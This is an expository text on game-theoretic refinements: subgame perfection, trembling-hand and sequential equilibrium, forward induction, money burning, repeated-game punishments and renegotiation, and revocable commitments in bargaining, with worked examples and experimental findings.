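Like the followers in the last section, a player who makes a threat may not see what happened before its move. An incumbent may know that a rival has entered its market but not how. Selten's test then does not cover the incumbent's response on its own, because no subgame can begin at a point that the incumbent cannot tell apart from others.

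### A threat that the test never examines

Suppose the entrant can launch nationally or locally, and the incumbent learns only that it has entered. The entrant's payoff comes first.

| | Incumbent: yield if entry occurs | Incumbent: fight if entry occurs |
|---|---|---|
| **Entrant: launch nationally** | 2, 2 | −1, 0 |
| **Entrant: launch locally** | 1, 3 | −2, 1 |
| **Entrant: stay out** | 0, 5 | 0, 5 |

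The threat to fight is still empty, since yielding earns the incumbent 2 more than fighting after either launch. But the incumbent's two decision points form one information set, so no subgame begins at either of them. The only subgame is the whole game, so every Nash equilibrium is subgame perfect, including the one in which the entrant stays out because the incumbent plans to fight.

The same gap can allow a bad plan even by a player who knows exactly what has happened. In a three-player example from Selten, nicknamed the horse after the shape of its game tree, player 1 chooses T or B. After B, player 2 chooses L or R, and R ends the game. After either T or L, player 3 chooses U or D without knowing which of the two was played.

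| | Player 3: U | Player 3: D |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 plays T** | 0, 0, 0 | 3, 2, 2 |
| **Player 1 plays B, player 2 plays L** | 0, 0, 1 | 4, 4, 0 |
| **Player 1 plays B, player 2 plays R** | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 |

T, R and D form a Nash equilibrium. But if player 2 had to move, she would get 4 from L and only 1 from R, and if she planned to play L, player 1 would switch to B. No subgame begins at her move, because it would split player 3's information set, so subgame perfection does not rule out her plan to play R.

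### Trembling-hand perfection

Selten (1975), in *Reexamination of the Perfectness Concept for Equilibrium Points in Extensive Games*, called his earlier use of the word "perfect" premature. He renamed the 1965 concept subgame perfection and introduced a stricter one, which removes unreached points altogether by supposing that players make mistakes:

1. Give every action at every information set a small minimum probability, so that play can reach every point in the tree.
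2. Find an equilibrium of this altered game, in which all players do as well as they can given everyone's mistakes.
3. Let the minimum probabilities shrink to zero. If the equilibria approach some set of strategies, those strategies are a trembling-hand perfect equilibrium.

The strategies need to pass this test for only one pattern of mistakes. Selten proved that every finite game has such an equilibrium if players never forget what they knew or did.

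In the entry game, the entrant might enter by mistake, so the incumbent does worse by planning to fight than by planning to yield, as in Rasmusen's argument about small mistakes. This is true however rare the mistakes are, so the incumbent fights only by mistake. The threat to fight therefore no longer deters the entrant, which launches nationally.

In the horse, if player 1 plays B by mistake 1% of the time, player 2's plan affects her payoff. With player 3 playing D 99% of the time, L is worth 3.96 to her and R is worth 1, so the equilibrium with T, R and D fails. The equilibrium with B, R and U passes. There, player 3 moves only if player 1 mistakenly plays T or player 2 mistakenly plays L, and U is the right reply if player 2's mistake is at least twice as likely as player 1's.

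Players in Selten's theory also guard against their own future mistakes, which can have odd results. In an example from van Damme, a player can secure a payoff of 1 by making two easy moves herself, or let the other player make a move that would give her the same payoff. Under Selten's theory, she may let him move if she thinks she is more likely to make a mistake than he is. In van Damme's variant, quasi-perfect equilibrium, players guard only against others' mistakes.

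### Sequential equilibrium

David Kreps and Robert Wilson proposed a different repair in 1982. They required players to say what they believe has happened whenever they have to move. A sequential equilibrium consists of strategies and beliefs, where a belief gives a probability to each point in an information set. It has to meet two conditions:

- **Sequential rationality.** At every information set, the player's strategy is the best from there on, given the player's belief and the other players' strategies.
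- **Consistency.** The beliefs are the limit of those that players would calculate if every action had a positive probability and play came closer and closer to the equilibrium.

Beliefs are consistent if they can be derived from a sequence of strategy profiles that give every action a positive probability and converge to the equilibrium. If the *k*th profile reaches the information set *h* with probability *Pₖ*(*h*) and the point *x* within it with probability *Pₖ*(*x*), the probability that the player at *h* assigns to *x* must be the limit of *Pₖ*(*x*)/*Pₖ*(*h*).

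The incumbent's threat fails because yielding is better whatever the incumbent believes about the launch. Player 2's plan in the horse also fails, because she knows where she is in the game and L is better for her if player 3 plays D.

Beliefs start to matter when the best response depends on the kind of launch. Suppose a local rival is easy to drive out, so fighting one leaves the incumbent with 4 instead of 1. If the incumbent thinks the launch is local with probability *μ*, fighting is worth 4*μ* and yielding is worth 2 + *μ*, so it fights if *μ* is above two thirds.

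The equilibrium in which the entrant stays out now passes both tests. If the entrant mistakenly launches locally three times as often as nationally, an incumbent that sees entry assigns a probability of 0.75 to a local launch. Fighting is then worth 3 and yielding 2.75. This ratio can stay the same as the mistakes become rarer, so the belief is consistent and the strategies are trembling-hand perfect. If mistaken national launches were three times as frequent as local ones, fighting would be worth 1 and yielding 2.25, so the incumbent would yield.

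Every trembling-hand perfect equilibrium is sequential, and every sequential equilibrium is subgame perfect. Hillas and Kohlberg report that trembling-hand perfect and sequential equilibria coincide except for unusual combinations of payoffs. They can differ because trembling-hand perfection requires each choice to be best while mistakes are still possible, whereas sequential equilibrium requires this only in the limit, as the probability of mistakes goes to zero. Suppose the two firms in the original entry game chose their plans simultaneously. An incumbent certain that the entrant was staying out would lose nothing by planning to fight, so the plan could be part of a sequential equilibrium. That equilibrium would not be trembling-hand perfect, because any chance of entry would make yielding the better plan.

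The consistency condition is harder to justify than sequential rationality. Kreps and Wilson suggested that a surprised player adopts a new hypothesis about how everyone has been playing and derives beliefs from it. Kreps and Ramey showed in 1987 that some consistent beliefs cannot be derived from any such hypothesis. Van Damme faults this justification more than the condition itself, because a player who adopted a new hypothesis should also respond to it rather than to the old equilibrium.

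### Which mistakes are believable

In the last version of the entry game, the threat works only if the incumbent believes a local launch is at least twice as likely as a national one. This belief looks strange because a local launch is worse for the entrant whether the incumbent yields or fights.

Roger Myerson's proper equilibrium (1978) excludes such beliefs by assuming that players try harder to avoid worse mistakes. If one action is worse for a player than another, the player chooses it with at most ε times the probability of the other, and ε shrinks to zero. An incumbent that sees entry is then almost certain that the launch is national, so it yields.

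Redrawing the tree has the same effect. Suppose the entrant first decides whether to enter and then chooses between a national and a local launch, and the incumbent still does not see which it chose. A subgame now begins once the entrant has decided to enter. In its only equilibrium, the entrant launches nationally and the incumbent yields, so even subgame perfection rules out the threat. The redrawing does not change either firm's opportunities, payoffs or relevant information. Hillas and Kohlberg give a similar pair of trees, which they regard as strategically identical even though the trees have different sequential equilibria.

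### Forward induction

An incumbent that rules out the local launch because no sensible entrant would choose it is using forward induction, which means reasoning about the purpose of a past move. Backward induction predicts a player's next move from what would be best from that point on, while forward induction also considers what the player has already done or given up.

The standard example uses the battle of the sexes, a game in which two people want to go out together but prefer different events. Ann gets 3 and Bob gets 1 if they both go to a concert, Ann gets 1 and Bob gets 3 if they both go to a match, and both get nothing if they go to different events. Ann has another invitation, worth 2 to her and nothing to Bob, which she first accepts or declines. If she declines, Bob learns this and they choose between the concert and the match simultaneously.

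| | Bob: concert | Bob: match |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann: accept the invitation** | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
| **Ann: decline, then concert** | 3, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Ann: decline, then match** | 0, 0 | 1, 3 |

If Ann and Bob both expect to go to the match should she decline the invitation, she accepts it. This is a subgame perfect equilibrium, and van Damme notes that it is even a proper equilibrium. Bob can treat an unexpected refusal as a slip and still expect Ann to go to the match.

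Forward induction gives him a better explanation:

1. Declining and going to the match earns Ann at most 1, which is less than the sure 2, so she would never plan it.
2. If she declines, she must therefore intend to go to the concert, and Bob does best to go there too.
3. Ann foresees this, declines the invitation and gets 3.

Ann gets as much as she would by committing to the concert, although she remains free to choose until the end. The argument depends on how much the invitation she gives up is worth. If it were worth only 0.5, she might decline it in the hope of either event, so Bob could not infer which one she expected.

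### Kohlberg and Mertens's argument

Elon Kohlberg and Jean-François Mertens made the general case for forward induction in 1986. They argued that a theory of games should have a solution for every game, that the solution should not depend on options no rational player would use, and that the theory should be consistent with both backward induction and the theory of individual decisions. They also argued that two games are equivalent if they differ only in whether a lottery over existing plans is listed as a separate option, since a player can always toss a coin.

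Ann's game shows how this leads to forward induction. Suppose that if Ann does not accept the invitation immediately, she can choose the concert, the match or a lottery. The lottery gives her the invitation with probability 0.6 and otherwise sends her to the concert. Bob chooses an event without knowing which of the three she has picked.

| | Bob: concert | Bob: match |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann: concert** | 3, 1 | 0, 0 |
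| **Ann: match** | 0, 0 | 1, 3 |
| **Ann: lottery** | 2.4, 0.4 | 1.2, 0 |

The lottery is better for Ann than the match whatever Bob does, so she never goes to the match. Bob then does best to go to the concert, and so does Ann. The only subgame perfect outcome gives Ann 3 and Bob 1. If adding a lottery that Ann could already have arranged should not change the solution, this outcome must also be the solution of the original game. The argument reaches the same result as forward induction using only backward induction and the equivalence of the two games.

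### The clash with backward induction

Those who reject this equivalence can keep a stricter form of backward induction, in which the choice between the concert and the match depends only on what can still happen. Harsanyi and Selten's theory of equilibrium selection takes this approach. Once Ann has declined, she and Bob are in symmetric positions, so the theory selects the mixed equilibrium, in which each goes to their favourite event with probability 0.75. Each then has an expected payoff of 0.75, so Ann should accept the invitation.

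Kohlberg and Mertens's requirements also conflict with a narrow reading of backward induction. Van Damme shows this with a game in which a dollar lies on a table. Ann can take it or leave it. If she leaves it, the amount doubles and Bob can take 2 dollars. If he leaves it too, the amount doubles again and Ann can take 4 dollars. If she leaves that, they get 3 dollars each.

By backward induction, Ann would take the 4 dollars, so Bob would take the 2, so Ann takes the first dollar. Ann would earn nothing by leaving the first dollar in the hope of taking the 4, because Bob would take the 2. By Kohlberg and Mertens's standard, we should therefore be able to delete that plan without changing the solution. But once it is deleted, Ann can leave the first dollar only if she will also leave the 4. Bob would then leave the 2 dollars to get 3, and Ann would leave the first dollar for the same reason,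 so deleting a plan that Ann was not going to use changes the solution.

Kohlberg and Mertens avoid the contradiction by making the solution a set of equilibria. Ann still takes the first dollar, but the set includes an equilibrium in which Bob would leave the money with probability 0.25. Leaving the dollar and hoping for 4 is then worth 1 to Ann, the same as taking it, so we can no longer delete that plan. Bob therefore need not assume that Ann is rational after she has left the dollar, the assumption that critics of backward induction dispute in the centipede game.

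Theorists have not agreed on a general definition of forward induction, and making the solution a set does not settle the question. In 1989, van Damme gave an example in which forward induction seems to rule out taking a sure payoff, but one of Kohlberg and Mertens's definitions of stability does not.

### Burning money

A player may be able to use forward induction even without a valuable alternative to give up. In *Signaling Future Actions and the Potential for Sacrifice*, Ben-Porath and Dekel (1992) study players who can destroy some of their own payoff before a game begins. Ben-Porath and Dekel credit van Damme with an earlier example of the same kind.

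Suppose the concert is now worth 5 to Ann and 1 to Bob, the match is worth 1 to her and 5 to him, and Ann has no other invitation. Before they choose, she can destroy 2 units of her own payoff in front of him.

1. If she burned 2 and went to the match, she would end up with at most −1. Going to the match without burning anything would give her at least 0, so she would never do this.
2. If Bob sees her burn the money, he therefore expects her at the concert and goes there. Burning guarantees her 5 − 2 = 3.
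3. If she burns nothing and goes to the match, she gets at most 1. She could have had 3 by burning, so Bob should expect her at the concert in this case too.
4. Ann burns nothing, they both go to the concert, and she gets 5.

The option to burn money secures Ann's favourite outcome even though she never uses it, whereas leaders who sink costs to show their resolve must actually incur those costs.

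Ben-Porath and Dekel prove a general version for finite games in which only one player can burn money and can choose among sufficiently small amounts. If that player has a unique best outcome, and the other player would lose by departing from it, repeatedly eliminating weakly dominated strategies leaves only that outcome, with no money burned. Shimoji gets the same result from extensive-form rationalisability, in which players interpret each other's moves as rational for as long as they can.

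Having only one amount to burn is not always enough. Suppose two players get 90 each if they coordinate on one action, 72 each if they coordinate on another, and nothing if they fail to coordinate. By randomising, a player can guarantee 40 without burning anything. Burning *b* therefore rules out an intention to play for 72 only if 72 − *b* is at most 40, so *b* must be at least 32. But burning that much leaves at most 58, so a player who burns nothing may still be playing for 72.

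If the player can burn any multiple of 10, the argument can proceed in steps:

| Amount burned | Most the player could get by then playing for 72 | What the player can already secure another way |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 32 | 40, by randomising |
| 30 | 42 | 50, by burning 40 |
| 20 | 52 | 60, by burning 30 |
| 10 | 62 | 70, by burning 20 |
| 0 | 72 | 80, by burning 10 |

In each row, playing for 72 is worse than an alternative the player already has, so the other player expects the better action. This holds even if the player burns nothing, as the last row shows.

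The result depends on who can burn money, and when. If Ann and Bob can both burn money, one after the other, whoever goes last gets their favourite event, whereas in a race to make a binding commitment the advantage goes to whoever commits first. Giving up a sure payoff is vulnerable in the same way. If Ann can give up a sure 2, but Bob can then burn 2 of his own, eliminating dominated strategies leads her to take the sure payoff. Ben-Porath and Dekel conclude that signalling future actions is problematic in many situations. Signalling a fact about oneself, such as one's competence, does not have this weakness, because the other player's reply cannot change the fact.

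### Experiments

The outside option is easier to test because it requires fewer steps of reasoning. In *Forward Induction in the Battle-of-the-Sexes Games* (Cooper, DeJong and colleagues, 1993), one player chose between a certain payoff and a battle of the sexes that paid 600 to one player and 200 to the other if they coordinated. The option changed how people played, but the study found only limited support for forward induction. Part of the effect arose because only one player had the option, which set that player apart and made one equilibrium more prominent. Even an invitation worth 0.5 could help Ann in this way, although declining it reveals nothing about her plans.

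Support was stronger where the players' interests coincided. In 1992 Cooper and colleagues offered an outside option before a stag hunt, a game with a safe equilibrium and another that is better for both players. When players gave up an option valuable enough to matter, the pair mostly reached the better equilibrium.

*An Experiment on Forward versus Backward Induction*, by Balkenborg and Nagel, found that Harsanyi and Selten's solution fitted players' choices much better than forward induction did. One explanation is fairness, since theories of fairness calibrated on simpler bargaining games predict that sufficiently selfish players will take the outside option. In 2016, Evdokimov and Rustichini asked players about their reasoning and found another obstacle: many first movers understood what giving up the option could signal but doubted that the other player would.

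Burning money requires even more confidence in the other player. Huck and Müller (2005), in *Burning money and (pseudo) first-mover advantages*, found that players who could burn money gained an advantage when the game appeared as a sequence of moves, but not when it appeared as a payoff table. The pattern fitted a general advantage from moving first better than it fitted forward induction. Beck and colleagues reported in 2013 that the option to burn money did not raise players' payoffs in their experiment, whether or not the players used it.

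An experiment with 96 students in Wrocław produced a more favourable result. The students collected coloured shapes instead of reading a payoff table, and practised for 16 rounds before the main 16. In one version of the game, a player could guarantee 3 points without burning anything, or burn 1 point and get 5 if the other player gave way. Players burned the point in more than a third of the rounds, and doing so made them more likely to get their preferred outcome. Burning had a weaker effect in a control group where players did not know which of their two opening moves would burn the point, so the advantage came partly from burning it deliberately, not just from moving first. These results support the claim that a visible sacrifice reveals a player's intentions, but they contradict the full theory, which predicts that nobody will need to burn anything.

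Experimenters have also tested forward induction in entry games. In a game modelled on Dixit's, incumbents usually kept the market to themselves even when they did not invest in capacity. They also tended to keep it in a game based on a model by Bagwell and Ramey, where forward induction predicts that the incumbent will have no advantage. Most participants still showed signs of forward induction in their choices, but they seemed to treat the incumbent as having an advantage simply because it moved first.

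## Punishment in repeated games and the temptation to forgive it

An incumbent that faces a single entrant has no reason to fight once the entrant is in the market. Now suppose a new entrant considers the market every year, without end, and knows how the incumbent treated earlier entrants. Entrants stay out as long as the incumbent has fought every entry so far. If it ever yields, all later entrants come in and it yields to them too. If one enters anyway while the incumbent's record is intact, fighting costs the incumbent 2 that year, but it then earns 5 in every later year instead of the 2 it would earn after yielding.

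Whether that is worthwhile depends on the discount factor δ, a number between 0 and 1 by which a player multiplies a payoff that arrives one period later. A payoff of 1 in every later period is worth δ + δ² + δ³ + …, or δ/(1 − δ), today. The incumbent therefore fights if 3δ/(1 − δ) is at least 2, that is, if δ is at least 0.4. Its threat then passes Selten's test, even though it has signed no contract and sunk no money.

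### Cooperation backed by retaliation

Repetition can also make promises credible. In this prisoner's dilemma, both players defect if they play only once.

| | Other: cooperate | Other: defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Now suppose the players repeat the game indefinitely, and both plan to cooperate until someone defects and then to defect forever. A player who defects gains 2 at once and loses 2 in every later round, so cooperation holds if 2δ/(1 − δ) is at least 2, which means δ is at least 1/2. The threat is credible because a player who expects the other to defect forever does best to defect too. No other punishment could sustain constant cooperation at a lower δ, since a player can always get at least 1 per round by defecting.

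The discount factor can also reflect the chance that the game will end. If players value all rounds equally but each round has a 25% chance of being the last, δ is 0.75.

### The folk theorem

A player's minmax payoff is the lowest payoff the others can hold that player to when the player responds as well as possible. It is 1 in the prisoner's dilemma and 0 in the quantity duopoly, where a firm that produces 120 leaves its rival unable to earn anything. No equilibrium of the repeated game can give a player an average payoff below this level. The folk theorem, which game theorists knew before anyone published it, is nearly the converse. If players are patient enough, any average payoffs that the game allows can arise in a Nash equilibrium, as long as all players get more than their own minmax payoff.

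The simplest proof has the other players hold a deviator to the minmax payoff forever, but punishing may hurt them so much that they would rather stop. James Friedman's 1971 version avoids such empty threats by having players return permanently to an equilibrium of the one-round game. This sustains any outcome that all players prefer to that equilibrium. In the duopoly, each firm earns 1,800 when both produce 30. A firm that cheats earns the most, 2,025, by producing 45. If both then produce the Cournot quantity of 40 forever, each earns 1,600, so the cheater gains 225 once and loses 200 in every later round. Collusion holds if the discount factor δ is at least 9/17, or about 0.53.

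Friedman's threat cannot sustain the Stackelberg outcome, in which one firm earns 1,800 and the other 900, because the second firm would earn more, 1,600, if the threat were carried out. Fudenberg and Maskin (1986), in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, proved that harsher punishments can also be credible. With two players, subgame perfect equilibria can produce every payoff in the folk theorem's range if δ is high enough. A patient firm can therefore earn a leader's profit without moving first, but the theorem also allows its rival to earn that profit instead, along with many other outcomes.

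These results require a future with no known end. If both players know which round is the last, backward induction leads to defection in every round. A small doubt about the other player can restore cooperation. Suppose each thinks there is a 1% chance that the other will follow the plan of permanent retaliation to the very end, even when that makes no sense. With *n* rounds left, a sane player who cooperates gets 3*n* if the other is such a "crazy" type and at least *n* − 1 otherwise, while one who defects gets at most *n* + 4. Cooperating is therefore better while at least 250 rounds remain. Fudenberg and Maskin show that varying the type of craziness, however unlikely it is, can produce any outcome in the folk theorem's range, so the doubt explains how cooperation is possible but does not narrow down what to expect.

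### Getting punishers to punish

A punisher may suffer more than the player it punishes. In one of Fudenberg and Maskin's examples, the deviator gets 0 while the punisher gets −2 in every round of the punishment. Other players could threaten a reluctant punisher with a longer punishment, but to carry that out they would need to face the threat of a still longer one themselves. When players discount the future, even an endless punishment imposes only a limited loss, so the sequence of threats eventually fails.

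Fudenberg and Maskin's solution for two players is to punish both at once. After any deviation, each player holds the other to the minmax payoff for a fixed number of rounds, then both return to the original plan. If either deviates during the punishment, it starts again, so a player has to complete it to get back to the better payoffs of the original plan.

With three or more players, the punishers may need a reward. After punishing a deviator, they move to a plan that gives each of them slightly more than if they had been the one punished. Such a reward is impossible if all players always receive the same payoff. Suppose three players each get 1 if they all choose the same side of a coin and 0 otherwise. Two of them could hold the third to 0 by choosing different sides, but they would also get 0. Fudenberg and Maskin prove that no subgame perfect equilibrium of this repeated game gives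 the players less than 1/4 on average, however patient they are.

Abreu (1988), in *On the Theory of Infinitely Repeated Games with Discounting*, showed that simple punishments can support any outcome that a subgame perfect equilibrium in pure strategies can produce. With *n* players, only *n* + 1 paths of play are needed: the intended path and one punishment path for each player. A player's punishment is the same whatever the deviation, and it restarts if that player deviates from it. Abreu calls a set of such punishments a penal code. Under an optimal penal code, a player who deviates gets the worst subgame perfect equilibrium for that player, which is the harshest credible punishment.

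Players can use a stick-and-carrot punishment, which is short and severe and is followed by a return to cooperation. In the duopoly, suppose that after any cheating both firms produce 50 for one round and then go back to 30. Each earns 1,000 in that round instead of 1,800, so cheating gains a firm 225 and costs it 800 one round later. Collusion holds if δ is at least 0.28, compared with 0.53 under permanent Cournot competition. The firms must also be willing to carry out the punishment. A firm that produced 35 instead of 50 during the punishment would earn 1,225, again a gain of 225, but it would face another round at 1,000 instead of returning to 1,800. The same value of δ therefore deters both kinds of cheating. Goldlücke and Kranz (2015) find that stick-and-carrot punishments are enough to support every equilibrium payoff in a broad class of games in which players can also pay each other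 money.

### Why both players might want to forget it

After one firm has cheated, both would earn more by skipping the punishment round at 50 and going straight back to 30. Subgame perfection does not rule out the punishment, because neither firm can gain by departing from it alone. But if the firms can talk, they could agree to skip it, and if they expect to do so, nothing deters them from cheating.

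*Renegotiation in Repeated Games* (Ray 2006) gives a two-round example. In the first round, the players can get 4 each, but either could get 5 by deviating. The one-round game has two equilibria, one giving each player 3 and the other giving each player 1. If they plan to play the better equilibrium in the second round when nobody has deviated and the worse one otherwise, a player who deviates gains 1 in the first round and loses 2 in the second. But if they can talk before the second round, they will presumably choose the better equilibrium whatever has happened. Deviating then goes unpunished, so the players can no longer sustain the payoff of 4.

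In *Renegotiation in Repeated Games* (1989), Farrell and Maskin call a subgame perfect equilibrium weakly renegotiation-proof if no history leads to a continuation that both players like less than another continuation of the same equilibrium. Ray says that Bernheim and Ray (1989) use the same definition. Permanent retaliation in the prisoner's dilemma fails this test because it gives each player 1 after a defection, while the original plan gives each player 3.

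Tit-for-tat starts by cooperating and then copies the other player's last move. Under this strategy, the punisher may want to forgive even without any discussion. If one player defects once, copying gives each player alternating payoffs of 5 and 0, whereas forgiving restores 3 per round. The punisher prefers to copy only if δ is at most 2/3, but the threat deters the first defection only if δ is at least 2/3. Even at exactly 2/3, tit-for-tat is not subgame perfect, because after both players have defected, either would gain by cooperating once.

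### Penance

According to a review of *Renegotiation-proof equilibria in repeated prisoners' dilemma* (1989), Farrell had conjectured in 1983 that only permanent defection could survive renegotiation in this game. The article, by Eric van Damme, refuted him. In an earlier version, van Damme (1986), in *Renegotiation-Proof Equilibria in Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, had already described the remedy, a punishment that always benefits the player who carries it out. The deviator does penance by cooperating for one round while the other defects, and then both cooperate again. If the deviator refuses, the penance starts again in the next round. Three comparisons show when this works:

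1. **Cheating.** A player who defects gets 5 and then 0, instead of 3 and then 3. The gain is 2 and the later loss is 3, so δ must be at least 2/3.
2. **Refusing penance.** A deviator who defects again gets 1 instead of 0, but then has to do penance in the next round instead of getting 3. Accepting is better if δ is at least 1/3.
3. **Forgiving.** The other player gets 5 from the penance and would get only 3 by letting the deviator off.

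Cooperation therefore holds if δ is at least 2/3, and the players never have a joint reason to cancel the punishment.

| Punishment after a defection | Lowest δ that sustains cooperation | Would both gain by cancelling it? |
|---|---|---|
| Both defect for ever | 0.50 | Yes |
| Both defect for two rounds | 0.62 | Yes |
| One round of penance | 0.67 | No |
| Two rounds of penance | 0.58 | No |

With a better punishment, the possibility of renegotiation does not increase the patience needed for cooperation. Farrell and Maskin (1989) state in *Renegotiation-Proof Equilibrium*, a reply to van Damme, that cooperation can be sustained for exactly the same discount factors with renegotiation as without it. With these payoffs and δ at 1/2, the deviator can cooperate for two rounds while the other player defects, then defect for one round while the other cooperates, after which both cooperate permanently.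 The deviator's payoffs of 0, 0, 5 and then 3 for ever are worth an average of 1 per round, the same as under permanent retaliation. At every stage, any other continuation that one player would prefer is worse for the other.

### Games in which forgiveness does more damage

For patient players, Farrell and Maskin reduce the question to whether each player can profit from punishing the other. There must be a pair of actions that gives the punisher at least its usual payoff, while the deviator gets less than its usual payoff even from its best reply. (In 2019, Günther, Kuzmics and Salomon, in *A note on "Renegotiation in repeated games"*, found a mistake in the proof and repaired it with slightly stricter conditions. Ray proves the result for the simpler case in which a single pair of actions produces the usual payoffs.)

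In the duopoly, a firm that cheats on an equal division can accept punishment by producing nothing while the other produces 60 and earns the full monopoly profit of 3,600. The firms cannot sustain a very unequal division of that profit. To hold a firm below 400, its rival has to produce more than 80, which earns the rival less than 3,200. If the small firm's usual share is below 400, the rival usually gets more than 3,200, so it would rather forgive than punish. Each firm must therefore receive at least a ninth of the profit. The Stackelberg division of 1,800 and 900 easily meets this condition. When firms sell identical products and compete on price, Farrell and Maskin find that each must get almost a third of the monopoly profit, because it is harder to punish a firm that can slightly undercut its rival.

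In some games, the possibility of renegotiation rules out cooperation. Consider a version of rock-paper-scissors in which a player gets 1 for a win and 0 for a loss or tie. Taking turns to win would give each player an average of 1/2, and patient players could sustain this if they couldn't renegotiate. But whatever mixture the punisher uses, a deviator who replies optimally wins at least as often as the punisher. Neither player can punish the other profitably, so the only equilibrium left is the one-round equilibrium, worth 1/3 each. Such games are exceptional. Evans and Maskin (1989) show in *Efficient Renegotiation-Proof Equilibria in Repeated Games* that for almost all payoffs in finite two-player games, patient players have at least one weakly renegotiation-proof equilibrium where no other feasible outcome would make both better off.

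### Which definition is right

Weak renegotiation-proofness may be too permissive. In the prisoner's dilemma, defecting for ever, whatever happens, satisfies it because that equilibrium contains no better continuation. Yet players who could agree to forget an offence could presumably also agree to start cooperating. Farrell and Maskin therefore define a strong version, in which no continuation may be worse for both players than another weakly renegotiation-proof equilibrium. This excludes permanent defection, but in some games no equilibrium satisfies it. Ray also questions whether the weak version is internally consistent, since players who expected its outcomes from tomorrow onwards could sometimes use them to support a better outcome today.

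The definition may also be too strict. Safronov and Strulovici (2014), in *Explicit Renegotiation in Repeated Games*, model the proposals that players make to each other and what happens when one is refused. Suppose a punishment in the prisoner's dilemma gives each player an average payoff of 2, and either player could propose returning to 3 each. If a refusal would lead to 1.5 for the proposer and 4 for the other player, the other player would refuse, and the proposer would do better to say nothing. Neither player therefore proposes ending the punishment, even though both would prefer to end it.

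In their model, patient players with frequent chances to renegotiate can sustain any feasible payoffs above 1 each in the prisoner's dilemma. This is the full range the folk theorem allows, but in other games renegotiation rules out part of that range. In a battle of the sexes that pays 3 to one player and 1 to the other if they meet, each can guarantee 0.75, but renegotiation-proof outcomes must give each at least 1. Safronov and Strulovici also contrast Farrell and Maskin's results with those of David Pearce, who argued in 1987 that players may be unable to sustain the most cooperative outcome because no punishment is both credible and severe enough. The disagreement is about which alternative agreements players would believe in after one has broken down, which cannot be determined from the payoffs alone.

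### What happens in experiments

Experimenters usually create an indefinite future by giving the game a chance of ending after each round. Pedro Dal Bó and Guillaume Fréchette pooled data from many repeated prisoner's dilemmas in *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (2018). People cooperated more when an equilibrium could support cooperation, but this did not guarantee that most of them would cooperate. Cooperation rates were high only when cooperating was a good choice even for someone quite unsure what the other player would do.

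The payoffs used here show how much this matters. Suppose a player must choose between retaliating permanently and always defecting, and thinks the other player has made the same choice.

| δ | Chance that the other starts by cooperating that makes cooperation worthwhile |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100% |
| 0.6 | 50% |
| 0.75 | 20% |
| 0.9 | 6% |

At a discount factor of 0.5, cooperation is an equilibrium but requires complete confidence that the other player will cooperate. Blonski and Spagnolo, in *Prisoners' Other Dilemma*, use risk dominance to derive a stricter threshold, which is 0.6 in this game. Unlike the usual threshold of 1/2, it depends on what a cooperator gets when the other player defects. If that payoff were −4 instead of 0, the stricter threshold would rise to about 0.78.

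In a 2019 study in which participants specified their strategies in advance, Dal Bó and Fréchette found that most chose to always defect, play tit-for-tat or retaliate permanently. Many participants therefore relied on a punishment that both sides would have liked to cancel. But participants could not talk to each other, so the result is weak evidence against theories of renegotiation.

Tit-for-tat was also common in an experiment by Fudenberg and colleagues (2012), in which chance sometimes reversed a player's intended action. *It's Payback time* reanalyses the data using Payback, a similar strategy that, unlike tit-for-tat, players can sustain in equilibrium. Payback accounts for most of the evidence previously credited to tit-for-tat. The data may therefore fit equilibrium play better than they first appeared to, though noisy choices make two such similar strategies hard to tell apart.

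David Cooper and Kai-Uwe Kühn tested renegotiation in *Communication, Renegotiation, and the Scope for Collusion* (2014). Their game had two stages, like Ray's example, so players could punish cheating in the first by choosing a worse equilibrium in the second. Explicit threats before the game were the most effective way to establish collusion. Collusion became more common when players could also talk between the stages, even though this should have undermined the threats. Players often used the second conversation to scold cheaters, which seems to have been an easy punishment that the monetary payoffs did not include.

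Miguel Fonseca and Hans-Theo Normann studied price competition among two to eight sellers in *Explicit vs. Tacit Collusion* (2012). Talking raised profits in markets of every size, and sellers kept colluding successfully after the experimenters switched off the chat. The experiment did not isolate the effect of renegotiation, because sellers used the chat to coordinate on prices in the first place as well as to settle conflicts.

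## Commitments that can be revoked

A commitment is revocable if its maker can withdraw it by accepting some loss, or if it binds only with some probability. For example, a union leader who has promised members a large pay rise can still sign for less and face their anger. Such commitments are easier to escape than an agreed punishment, which players can cancel only with each other's consent.

Most of the theory is about bargaining. Suppose two bargainers each announce what share of a fixed sum they want. If the demands add up to 100% or less, each gets what it asked for. If they add up to more and neither side can back down, both get nothing. This happens if both demand 60%, as it did to Schelling's buyer and seller when their letters crossed. But 60% and 40% are best replies to each other, as are 90% and 10%, so many equilibria involve no loss. In a survey chapter for a 2022 book edited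 by Karagözoğlu and Hyndman, Topi Miettinen credits Renou and Bade and colleagues with a more general result. If commitments are free, permanent and certain to succeed, every equilibrium outcome of the original game is still an equilibrium outcome once players can commit. Deadlock under these conditions is a failure to coordinate, but when commitments are less reliable, even rational bargainers may be unable to avoid it.

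### When the cost of backing down is a surprise

Vincent Crawford first modeled Schelling's argument rigorously in *A Theory of Disagreement in Bargaining* (1982). Each bargainer makes a demand before knowing its penalty for backing down. If the demands are incompatible, each learns its own penalty but not the other's, and both then decide at the same time whether to stand firm.

A small example shows how this can go wrong. Suppose each bargainer can ask for 50% or 80%, and backing down is impossible 10% of the time and carries no penalty otherwise. A bargainer who backs down alone gets the share the other didn't ask for. If both back down, they share equally, and if neither does, they get nothing.

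| | Other asks for 50% | Other asks for 80% |
|---|---|---|
| **Asks for 50%** | 50, 50 | 18, 72 |
| **Asks for 80%** | 72, 18 | 32, 32 |

When only one side asks for 80%, the other gives way whenever it can, so the greedy side gets its 80% nine times in ten. When both ask for 80%, a bargainer who is free to back down does not know whether the other will. In the symmetric equilibrium each stands firm 60% of the time. Standing firm is then worth 0.4 × 80 = 32, and so is backing down, which yields 50 with probability 0.4 and 20 with probability 0.6. The table is a prisoner's dilemma. Both ask for 80%, and they end in deadlock 36% of the time even though each could usually have backed down for nothing. (There are also equilibria in which one particular side always gives way if it can, but nothing in the situation determines which.)

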